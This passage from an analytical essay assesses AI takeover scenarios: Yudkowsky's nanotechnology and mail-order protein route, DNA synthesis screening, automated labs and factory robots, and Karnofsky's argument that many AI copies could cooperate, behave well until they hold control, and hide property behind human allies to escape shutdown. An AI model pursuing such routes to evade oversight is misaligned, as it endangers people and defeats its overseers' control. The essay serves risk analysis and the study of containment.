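The scenario's later steps, from proteins to hard machines, have much less evidence behind them. In 2023 titotal reviewed the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. The group planned to show that diamond mechanosynthesis worked, then assemble complex structures, run many assemblers in parallel and finally build a factory that could copy itself. It expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

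As far as titotal could tell, the group's listed publications were all theoretical. One paper simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Ordinary grips don't work at that scale, so the tool has to bond to the atoms and then break the bond. When the simulated tool pulled back, it usually took the carbon with it, and the best version failed four times out of five. A later paper by the group reported reliable simulated transfers.

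The collaboration's one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. It had obtained only a few images of the surface, which were too poor to show whether an atom had gone where it should. The team had more success with silicon. titotal concluded that research on diamond mechanosynthesis had more or less ended, and guessed that at the current rate nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. He also quoted Yudkowsky's 1999 prediction that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

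The field has since revived. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose research team includes Freitas and Merkle, reversed the usual arrangement of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which images a surface with an extremely fine probe. In its version, specially made molecules on the surface image a flat silicon probe above them, and can also remove atoms from the probe or add atoms to it. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues removed a single chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials (*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, 2025).

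In May 2026 the company deposited pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a hydrogen-covered silicon surface (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). The largest pattern had nine pairs, or 18 atoms. The team also built two chains of four carbon atoms side by side. The four steps succeeded in 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of trials, so an attempt at the whole structure should succeed about 70 per cent of the time.

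These results make part of titotal's account out of date, since researchers can now put carbon where they want it. The tool resembles the one in the old simulation, with a cage-shaped molecule and a germanium atom holding the carbon pair. But the researchers worked on silicon, in a vacuum at about minus 269 degrees Celsius, and used a large instrument for positioning. A gear designed by Drexler has about 3,500 atoms. If a machine placed those atoms in pairs and each of the 1,750 placements had a 99.9 per cent chance of success, about one gear in six would be free of errors. A builder could repair some mistakes or tolerate others, but a self-copying factory would need a great many such parts, as well as a way to gather materials and energy.

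### How far thinking can replace experiments

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* argues that no AI could go straight from a design to a working nanomachine. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested every chip on it, but nobody has tested the parts of a new kind of nanomachine. The physics that governs those parts is known, but no computer can apply it exactly to a system of that size. The AI would therefore have to build prototypes in good laboratories and learn from how they failed.

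Some commenters replied that chemists have approximate methods that run far faster than an exact calculation and often give good answers. A designer can also leave a margin for error, as people did when they built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. Another commenter thought the scenario was circular, because the AI would need huge computing power to design nanomachines by simulation and might need nanomachines to get that computing power. This is less of a problem for an AI that already runs in a large data centre.

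The recent work on silicon gives both sides some support. When a tool with a carbon pair touches the surface and pulls back, either of two bonds can break, and their calculated strengths differ by less than 1 per cent. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) could not predict the outcome on bare silicon from the calculations. The tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 trials, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom. Such uncertainty limited the team to about five steps in a row when it wanted a particular structure. The researchers found by experiment that the same tool put its carbon in the intended place in 184 of 197 trials on the hydrogen-covered surface that Cowie and colleagues used.

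Blue and colleagues then made a tool intended only to remove silicon. They replaced the earlier tool's germanium atom with a carbon atom, which they calculated would form a stronger bond, and shortened the groups that attach the tool to the surface. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 recorded trials. Theory predicted the right design because the difference in bond strength was large enough to matter. An intelligent designer would look for designs with large, predictable differences, much as Yudkowsky expects an AI to choose proteins that are easy to predict. It would need fewer experiments than the researchers did, but it is difficult to see how it could have known every result in advance.

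Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that an AI could avoid experiments entirely. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are spent travelling by horse. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip still takes 72 minutes. The hour in the shop stands for experiments, and they think a superintelligence could shorten that too, by finding answers in old data, running many tests at once, inventing faster tests or building a device that works whichever theory is true.

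They support this with examples from science. The Human Genome Project finished two years early, and researchers did most of the mapping in its last two years with better methods and equipment. Engineers prepare a space probe with great care because they can't easily repair it after launch. Einstein's general theory of relativity wasn't tested on new data until a solar eclipse in 1919, but careful people had good reason to accept it sooner because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not.

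The examples show that clever people can save time on experiments, but not that they can save enough for the scenario to work. The genome project still took thirteen years. Space probes work on their first flight partly because engineers test the components on Earth. Einstein had centuries of astronomical records to explain, and his theory is a compact set of equations. But the behaviour of a new tool on a silicon surface depends on many specific facts that may never have been recorded.

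Suppose people would need 20 years to develop some technology and would spend two of those years waiting for experiments. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need two years. To finish in a week, it would also have to make the experiments about a hundred times faster. Whether it could depends on the equipment available, including how much laboratories can do without people. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this constraint as "a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem", which is plausible, but they don't estimate the delay for nanotechnology.

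The critics have shown that nobody knows how to get from mixed proteins to hard, self-copying machines, and that the people closest to building such machines still learn by trial and error. They haven't shown that the machines are impossible or that a superintelligence would need decades. Living cells prove that self-copying molecular machines can exist, and AlphaFold removed what had seemed a serious obstacle. But the claim that the remaining work is mostly thinking is still a guess, and Yudkowsky and Soares call it their "best guess". The one-week timeline that Yudkowsky imagined in 2008 has the least support, because it isn't based on any estimate of the experiments needed.

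The need for experiments especially constrains a boxed AI, because each experiment requires instructions to leave the box, results to come back, and somebody to do the work or own the machines that do it. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* therefore suggests that an AI's operators could delay this route for years. The post also argues that the AI could not easily hide the research inside an unrelated project, because that project's experiments would not provide the right data. This claim is probably too strong for the early stages, where work on new medicines and work on molecular machines could use many of the same proteins. It is more convincing for the later stages, which have few other uses.

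### If the example fails

If the protein story fails, proponents usually answer that a superintelligence would find another route. In the river example, there may still be a bridge even if the current is too strong for swimming. But if swimming was the only evidence that the traveller could cross, there is no longer any evidence of a crossing. Likewise, the protein story can set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do only if the story itself holds up.

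How much weaker the argument becomes depends on why the example failed. If diamond is an awkward material, the failure is weak evidence against using other materials and no evidence against routes that don't need new technology. If inventing machines takes years of physical trials, the problem affects every route that relies on a new invention.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose ten routes depend on new technology. If thinking can replace most experiments, each route has an independent 30 per cent chance of working, and if it can't, each has a 2 per cent chance. Someone who considers the two cases equally likely should put the chance that at least one of the last nine routes works at 56 per cent. Learning only that the first route fails should lower that figure to about 50 per cent, while learning that thinking can't replace most experiments should lower it to 17 per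 cent.

The evidence so far shows that some experiments are necessary for the kind of machine Yudkowsky described, but not how many a superintelligence would need. That is a reason to lower the estimated likelihood of all routes that require new technology, especially those that are supposed to be finished within days.

Routes that use existing means are largely unaffected. An AI might influence people, make money or take control of computers without inventing new machines. Even the post against nanobots says that there are probably much easier ways to kill everyone, but it adds that those ways would leave the AI unable to maintain its computers or make new ones. In the original scenario, the AI needed a helper for one small task and could then do without people. Without a way to build infrastructure quickly, it would need people or existing machines for much longer, and the people guarding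 it would have more time to notice what it was doing.

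## How orders for synthetic DNA are checked

The AI in the mail-order scenario needs a firm that makes biological molecules to order. Many such firms now check their orders, and governments have also tried to guard this step. The firms started checking because they feared human attackers, not a superintelligence. But somebody had described this route in public before most of the safeguards existed, so its history gives some idea of how well people can guard a route they foresee.

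A DNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, and the order of the units is its sequence. A customer sends a DNA synthesis company a sequence as text, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Cells use DNA as instructions for making proteins, so a researcher who wants a newly designed protein usually orders DNA that encodes it. Most customers have ordinary reasons, and the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) mentions new medical products, recycling methods and materials among the uses.

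### The two checks

A company can check both the order and the customer. Software searches the order for "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also flags many harmless orders, so a person often has to review the results. Staff confirm the customer's identity and look for signs of a legitimate purpose, such as a post at a research institution or a record of publications.

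Companies need both checks because the same order can be innocent or alarming, depending on who places it. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to buy part of a dangerous virus, while an unknown buyer with no laboratory probably doesn't. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, part of the US health department, describes the aim in its *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* as keeping sequences of concern from people "without a legitimate need for them".

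The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, finds that checking sequences is now cheap and free software can do it. Checking customers costs more because it takes staff time. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18, with accuracy at least as good as a human reviewer's.

### From voluntary checks to federal rules

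When Yudkowsky's chapter came out in 2008, the US government had guidelines for researchers who worked with modified DNA but none for the companies that sold it. A government advisory board recommended developing screening systems for suppliers and users of synthetic DNA, and industry acted soon afterwards, according to IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*. In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, its members agreed to a shared protocol for checking orders and customers, keeping records and reporting suspicious orders to the authorities. They updated the protocol in 2017.

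The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced its own guidance in November 2009 and released it in 2010. The stated purpose of HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) was to reduce the risk from "individuals with ill intent". Its successor, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), set baseline standards for the industry and described good practice for everyone who buys, uses or passes on synthetic DNA. Under the 2023 guidance, suppliers and customers should confirm that each recipient of a sequence of concern is legitimate and record the transfer, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. The guidance also covers makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that produce DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Companies were not required to follow either version.

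On 29 April 2024, the White House tied the advice to federal life-science funding. Under its framework, researchers who received this funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that met its screening requirements. The White House presented screening as a safeguard against the misuse of "AI-enabled biotechnologies", by which it meant people using AI tools to cause harm, not an AI placing orders for its own purposes.

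The framework's duty on buyers was due to start on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days after that date, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

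Suppliers used to declare that they complied. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, will set standards for screening and test whether screeners meet them. HHS will publish a list of approved suppliers, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Suppliers must check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised.

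An institution that breaks the policy's rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes these penalties in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026).

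The policy takes full effect in October 2027, almost eighteen years after the first HHS notice. Voluntary checks began much sooner, so orders did not go entirely unchecked in the meantime. But containment by design requires barriers to be ready before the AI runs, and here it took all those years to turn a recognised danger into a rule with tests and penalties. Progress was slow partly because the problem has received little effort. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full time on the security of DNA synthesis.

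### What is mandatory in late 2026

No general US law requires DNA suppliers to screen orders. The November policy sets screening requirements as a condition of federal life-science funding, but these are still being phased in, and screening is otherwise voluntary. A later administration could change the policy, since it is an executive one. NIST's part of the work also depends on its budget. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan screening bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, into one law that covers the whole market and has NIST test screening software on AI-designed sequences. Major US suppliers have endorsed market-wide legislation, partly because companies that pay for screening must compete with any that don't.

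The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would make screening a legal requirement. Most of the Act loosens regulation, but IFP reports that screening is one of its core security provisions. The European Commission introduced the draft in December 2025, and politicians and industry were still debating it in July 2026, according to The Munich Eye's *EU Faces Scrutiny Over Biotech Competitiveness Measures*. The draft cannot become law until the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopt it.

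The United Kingdom has also not yet required screening, though IFP reports that the government named mandatory screening as a priority in its 2025 biological security strategy. IFP wrote in June 2026 that governments had yet to put such mandates into practice. It cites an estimate that each pound spent on mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 in benefits from preventing pandemics, or a net £150 million a year over 20 years. Any such estimate depends heavily on how likely an engineered pandemic is, which nobody knows well.

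Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that US rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, even without a treaty, because they want to keep their American customers. IFP found at least one example, a German supplier that started using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

### The case for a strong chokepoint

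IFP calls synthetic DNA the best chokepoint against engineered pandemics. It and its research partners assessed more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. Nearly every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, while many other supplies matter only for a few kinds of pathogen. It is also easier to infer a buyer's purpose from a DNA order than from an order for pipettes. Long pieces of DNA are hard to make accurately, so only about 200 companies sell them, and roughly 70 per cent of those companies are in the United States, China and the EU.

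Checking orders for synthetic DNA lets a few governments guard against a very large number of possible projects without listing them. A supplier that spots part of a dangerous virus in an order doesn't need to know what the buyer plans to do with it. Chokepoints are supposed to work this way, which is evidence against the claim that designers can block only the routes they have imagined.

IFP also argues that imperfect screening is still useful, because it does more than block orders. Checks deter people who fear an investigation, and records help the police find those who try anyway. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police trace stolen cars. Fewer than 2 per cent of cars carried one in the American cities that introduced it, but car theft there fell sharply because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it. But in IFP's own model of DNA screening, checks by only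 a few suppliers achieve almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly once more than 50 to 60 per cent take part. IFP's target is over 80 per cent by 2030.

The evidence that screening stops attacks is mostly indirect. Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, which could mean that the checks deter people or that hardly anyone has tried. The attacker in IFP's model is also human, and may give up after weighing the risk of arrest. A superintelligence can't be arrested, but it might avoid suspicious orders if discovery would lead its owners to switch it off. Its human helpers would have reason to fear arrest if they knew they were doing something wrong.

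IFP's claim is also about pathogens. An AI that influenced people or took control of computers might never need DNA, in which case these checks would not affect it. The checks do apply to the mail-order scenario, which depends on custom molecules, but they might not block it.

### Orders with no recognisable hazard

Sequence screening looks for hazards that people have already identified, so it can miss a dangerous sequence that nobody has yet recognised as one. Only refusing every order would be sure to stop such a sequence.

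The proteins in Yudkowsky's scenario are parts for a machine. They would not have to be toxins or come from any pathogen, and each might be harmless alone. On this view, a superintelligence would not need to order anything that people could recognise as a hazard, and the supplier's reviewers could read the entire order and still not know what it was for.

Nobody can test this claim on a superintelligence, but specialists have found a milder form of the problem in ordinary research. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues that advances in DNA design and synthesis strain rules tied to particular sequences and organisms. Her example is synthetic cells, engineered systems that range from biochemical mixtures that can't reproduce to cell-like things with their own genomes. She proposes that regulators look at what a system does, what it is for and where people will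 use it. That would cover some hazards that aren't on any list, but regulators would still have to work out what a new system does, and they might be unable to do so for a superintelligence's design.

In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that the software suppliers use to screen DNA orders did not reliably recognise harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. Suppliers had to update their software in response. Stewart reports in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that such updates could catch most sequences disguised by the AI tools of the time.

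Some newer programs also try to predict what a sequence does instead of only comparing it with known pathogens. CSET's *Safeguarding Mail-Order DNA Synthesis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had already pointed out that AI could strengthen screening as well as weaken it. Stewart considers it an open question whether the checks can keep up. Screening would be less likely to stop a superintelligence than present AI tools, since a superintelligence would by definition understand biology better than the people who maintain the software. Defenders can repair a weakness after they find it, but the scenario assumes that they may not get the chance after the first failure.

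Google DeepMind researchers developed SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept. A supplier could use the mark to learn where a design came from even if its purpose was unclear. This works only for design tools whose makers add the mark, so it is more useful for tracing the products of ordinary software than for containing a superintelligence that designs proteins itself.

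The check on customers doesn't depend on understanding the sequence, but it looks for people with bad intentions or no proper reason to buy. The customer for a boxed AI's designs would probably be the laboratory that owns it, a real institution hoping for a new medicine, so checking the customer wouldn't reveal any harmful intention on the AI's part. In the original scenario, too, the helper doesn't know what the proteins are for.

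Suppliers could refuse every sequence whose function people didn't already understand. That would guard against hazards nobody has thought of, but it would also stop much of the research that synthetic DNA makes possible. A narrower rule would let ordinary research continue. The owners of a boxed AI know which designs came from it, and they could agree not to order any of them until independent scientists had worked out what they do. The owners would give up only the inventions that nobody could explain, though those may be the ones they most wanted.

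Even checks that can't recognise a dangerous design may help if the AI needs many orders. Building a new kind of molecular machine would probably take a long series of experiments, and each order leaves a record and gives somebody a chance to ask questions. If each order had an independent 2 per cent chance of leading to a serious inquiry, the chance of at least one inquiry in 100 orders would be about 87 per cent. In practice the chances would not be independent, because reviewers who all lack the same fact could miss the danger in every order. An inquiry would also have to come early enough to prevent harm. Eight years of records would be useful if the project took years, but would help little if it finished in the week Yudkowsky imagined.

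## Automated laboratories and factories

In the mail-order scenario, the AI orders from firms that people run. A more ambitious claim is that an AI could gain control of laboratories, factories and robots and make things itself. It might break into other people's machines or buy services as a customer, or people might give it control because that makes them money.

Just breaking into an automated laboratory or factory would give an AI less power than it might seem. A machine can make only what its tools and materials allow, its owner may notice that it is making the wrong thing, and somebody can cut the power. The AI would have to keep the machine supplied and repaired without raising suspicion until its project was finished.

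Buying is simpler, because some firms already sell automated laboratory work. Customers send instructions through software, robots carry out the experiments, and the data comes back through the software. But a customer needs money, and the supplier can refuse the order, as suppliers of synthetic DNA can.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives the most weight to people handing over control. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he expects companies to use huge numbers of AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable. Some of those AIs might run large numbers of robots and even weapons. This scenario is easier to defend than the other two because the AIs don't need to break in anywhere or buy anything secretly. They only have to be useful and behave well until they have enough control, and the owners who profit from them will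 resist taking that control back.

Connecting an AI to automated laboratories and factories fits Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that developers won't keep AI in a box. The owners give the AI this access, so it doesn't have to break out.

### A laboratory directed by GPT-5

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which they gave GPT-5, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, limited control of Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. They aimed to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the best mixtures are hard to find by intuition because the many ingredients affect one another.

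The researchers set the goal of making one standard test protein as cheaply as possible. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, and a program rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots then combined the ingredients and measured how much protein each mixture produced. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notes interpreting them and designed the next batch.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports testing 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates, in six rounds over six months. OpenAI's announcement gives higher totals of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Both report that the best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre.

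People still did much of the physical work, including preparing the ingredients and loading and unloading the machines. When GPT-5's notes described very different results from identical mixtures, staff changed some of the stock solutions so that the robots could measure them out more precisely. They also bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. The record price comes from tests in small tubes, which the researchers handled manually.

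It is hard to tell how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. Costs fell and yields rose sharply in the fourth round, when the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. But they had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract that go into every mixture. The experiment had no comparison group in which human scientists used the same robots and improved materials. It also covered only one protein, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the experiment's limitations significant.

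The experiment shows that an AI can direct a great deal of physical work by sending text to a suitable machine. GPT-5 needed no body and no new technology. But it only chose what went into the mixtures. People chose the purpose, bought the supplies and could stop the work at any time. GPT-5 also suggested several enzymes, but the team couldn't buy most of them and left those out.

The timing is relevant to the dispute over whether thinking can replace experiments. The robots tested thousands of mixtures side by side, but each round took about a month on average. A better thinker might have needed fewer rounds, but the experiment gives no way to estimate how many.

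### Laboratories that run overnight

Another robotic laboratory, the A-Lab at Berkeley in California, makes and tests new materials. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the lab works through the night and runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People decide what it should look for and deal with the jammed racks and spilled samples that the robots can't clear themselves. The system alerts a graduate student, who logs in from bed, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem.

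The A-Lab also shows that fast results can be unreliable. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. An AI trying to develop a technology in secret would not have outside researchers to find its mistakes.

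Some faults are hard to find because no instrument is set up to detect them. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months on a failing project before discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling a reaction. To notice this, a robot would have had to pick up the dish and see an unexpected oily film. A superintelligence might have suspected the gasket much sooner, but it would still have needed a camera or a person to check.

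Robotic laboratories also take a long time to set up. The chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik said in 2023 that a self-driving laboratory takes years to build and then runs "like a Ferrari" (quoted in Ball, *Must Go Faster*, 2026). AI may shorten the setup time. In November, DeepTech深科技's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室”* (2026) reported that a University of Toronto team had used an AI to build a digital twin, a detailed computer model of a laboratory, and then complete real chemistry experiments. Better planning can reduce the time people spend arranging equipment and writing instructions for it, but they still have to wait for missing instruments to arrive.

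### Robots in factories

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that companies installed more than 600,000 during the year, 59 per cent of them in China, and forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If annual installations grew steadily from 2026 to 2029 and no robots were scrapped, the total would still reach only about 8 million by the end of 2029.

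The count measures how many robots software moves, not how much an AI decides, and it leaves out other factory machines that run on software. Most industrial robots repeat motions that engineers have programmed for one product on one line. An AI that took over a welding robot could use it only to weld, in one place, whatever arrived in front of it.

Robots are also common outside factories. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 117,000 of them for transport and logistics, according to IFR (2026). Łysoń (2026) reports that Amazon alone has a million robots.

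Amazon has also introduced an AI agent called Project Eluna. Greenawalt (2025), in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, describes it as helping human operators make better-informed decisions, so people still have the final say. The same announcement introduced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. Four months later Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay, though it kept the underlying technology. A company can easily withdraw a machine while it has other ways to do the work. Karnofsky's argument concerns a later stage, when the business could no longer run without its AIs.

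Humanoid robots could matter more than their numbers suggest, because they can in principle use tools and buildings designed for people. An AI with enough of them might not need to rebuild a factory before using it for something else. Shipment estimates for the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one worldwide count of 19,100 and another, from the research firm Counterpoint, of more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Counterpoint found that shipments had almost quadrupled in a year.

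Few of these robots are used in manufacturing. According to Counterpoint figures reported in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* (杨, 2026), 13 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing, 5 per cent to logistics, and more than 60 per cent to entertainment, research, education and data collection. The manufacturing share is fewer than 3,000 robots, about 1 per cent of the ordinary industrial robots that factories install in half a year. *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (东方财富网, 2026) reports that shipments for the year passed 38,000 by the end of September, but that most of the recent growth was in parks, shops and other public places.

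The robots that work in factories have simple jobs. Humanoids from the American company Figure began sorting parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in the summer of 2026 (Darth Sahara, *BMW запустила гуманоидных роботов Figure 03 в производстве*, 2026). People are still faster at factory work, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

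*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure also tested its robots in 30 homes they had not been in before, on tasks such as folding towels and making beds. They completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. At a 56 per cent success rate, a robot would complete ten such tasks in a row only about once in 330 attempts, unless it could notice its failures and try again. Unattended production would need far more reliable machines, though a factory is more orderly than a home and engineers can arrange it to suit the robots.

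### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky argues that AIs could take control even if none of them was a superintelligence. He assumes only a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computation used to train the first one would be enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

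The AI copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. They could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, so their number might reach billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks anyone who would worry about those people should worry about the AIs too.

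People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would hinder the AIs, but he thinks there would be so many of them that they would probably find a way to obtain property and computers that were safe from shutdown. For example, human allies might own the property on paper, making it hard for the authorities to see what was happening. The AIs could then expand as a company does, by earning money and building more. He calls this part of the essay speculative and offers it as a set of examples.

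The argument depends heavily on the AIs cooperating. Karnofsky assumes that they work together against people because he wants to ask what would happen if they did. Copies of one system might well share a goal, but AIs from rival companies might not, and some might report the others. Karnofsky considers the objection that many different AIs would keep one another in check. He replies that this doesn't help if they are willing to coordinate, which is true but repeats his assumption.

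The copies would also have few robots to do physical work. If 300 million copies controlled every industrial robot in the world, there would be one robot for every 60 copies. Nearly all the copies could do only work that a person can do at a desk, and would need people for everything else. Karnofsky expects people to build many more robots before any conflict, and his argument is much stronger if they do.

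Karnofsky's argument is a reason to worry about AI, but it doesn't support the premise that a superintelligence would find routes its designers had missed. Earning money, renting buildings, hiring staff and running factories are all familiar activities, and he has described the route in public. If he is right, designers could foresee a route to disaster and still fail to block it, because blocking it would mean giving up the profits.

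It also gives containment a larger role. An AI that may only talk to Alice has no salary, no staff and no robots. A box that kept it in that position would block the main version of Karnofsky's route, in which companies spread AIs through the economy themselves. He also considers a more cautious world, which he thinks might be more dangerous in many ways because an AI that copied itself there would face little competition for server space. But that AI would first have to escape and obtain the servers, so his argument there again depends on whether a box can hold it.

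### How long it takes to build things

Even a billion excellent planners would need somebody to mine the ore, make the machine tools and deliver the parts, which takes time however good the plan is. On this objection, an AI might know exactly what to build and still need years to build it.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examines how much anyone knows about those delays. It separates two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that AIs will improve very quickly once they automate AI research, which Epoch finds quite plausible. The second is that enough such AIs could build radically new technologies within a couple of years. Cotra, for example, thinks molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft travelling near the speed of light would probably arrive a year or two into the process. Epoch complains that people rarely work out how hard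 any particular technology would be to build.

Epoch wants researchers to choose one technology, state their assumptions about the AIs, including how many there are, how fast they think and what machines they control, and estimate the time and resources required. It doesn't claim that building must be slow. Until researchers make such estimates, the industrial objection is as poorly supported as the forecasts it is used against.

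Epoch knows of only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system in an economy with abundant robot labour. Binder found that such an economy could double its capacity within weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, capacity would grow about 8,000-fold in a year. By comparison, the stock of industrial robots is growing at 9 per cent a year, which doubles it in about eight years.

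Factories buy robots when they expect to profit from them, so the growth rate of 9 per cent is weak evidence of how fast robots could multiply if that were the goal. Binder's estimate is closer to a physical limit, but it assumes abundant robot labour, which an AI would lack at the start. It is unclear how long it would take to get from 5 million specialised robots to enough general-purpose ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a long essay from 2025, predicts that AI will bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, along with very fast industrial growth. It predicts less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

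Epoch suggests estimating what weaker AIs could build, in response to critics who might say that nobody can estimate this for a superintelligence, just as a novice can't predict a grandmaster's moves. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. That would be a lower bound with real support, which the mail-order scenario lacked. If the expert-level AIs couldn't do it, proponents would have to say which further ability would let a superintelligence succeed.

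Epoch also points out that people have sometimes analysed a technology correctly long before it existed, though it admits that it chose its examples to make the point. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. That delay gives some support to the industrial objection, but few people worked on rockets for much of that time, so it doesn't show how long a determined effort would have taken.

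### Whether existing industry would be enough

Proponents can reply that an AI that can redirect existing industry doesn't need to build a new one. Factories already have machines, electricity, suppliers and trained staff. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could work with people, some of whom wouldn't know the purpose, to manufacture many robots that the AIs could later control. If managers already relied on AIs to plan production, a change of plan might look like an ordinary business decision.

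The argument that a superintelligence could redirect existing factories is strongest where the new product resembles the old one. A robot factory can make more robots immediately, but a washing-machine factory would need new tools and parts before it could make them. For a technology that nobody has built, such as nanotechnology, redirected factories would still have to wait for experiments. The factories would also still have human workers, who could ask questions or stop work.

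Records of how long real factories take to switch products would help settle the dispute, especially if they separated planning time from waiting time. An AI could greatly shorten the planning, but it would save much less time overall if most of the delay comes from waiting for tools and materials.

It would also help to know how long automated plants can run without human help. Suppose a production chain has 100 machines, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of needing human help each day. At least one machine would need help on about 63 per cent of days, and the chance of a full week without any would be less than one in a thousand. If robots could repair most of these faults, the chain would need human help far less often, so progress in general-purpose robots matters more here than the number of robots.

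Evidence of this kind could come from ordinary industry, without any experiment on a dangerous AI. If factories began to change products and run for months with nobody inside, the industrial objection would be much weaker. If conversions kept stalling because only a few suppliers could make the necessary parts, people could slow down an AI's project at those suppliers.

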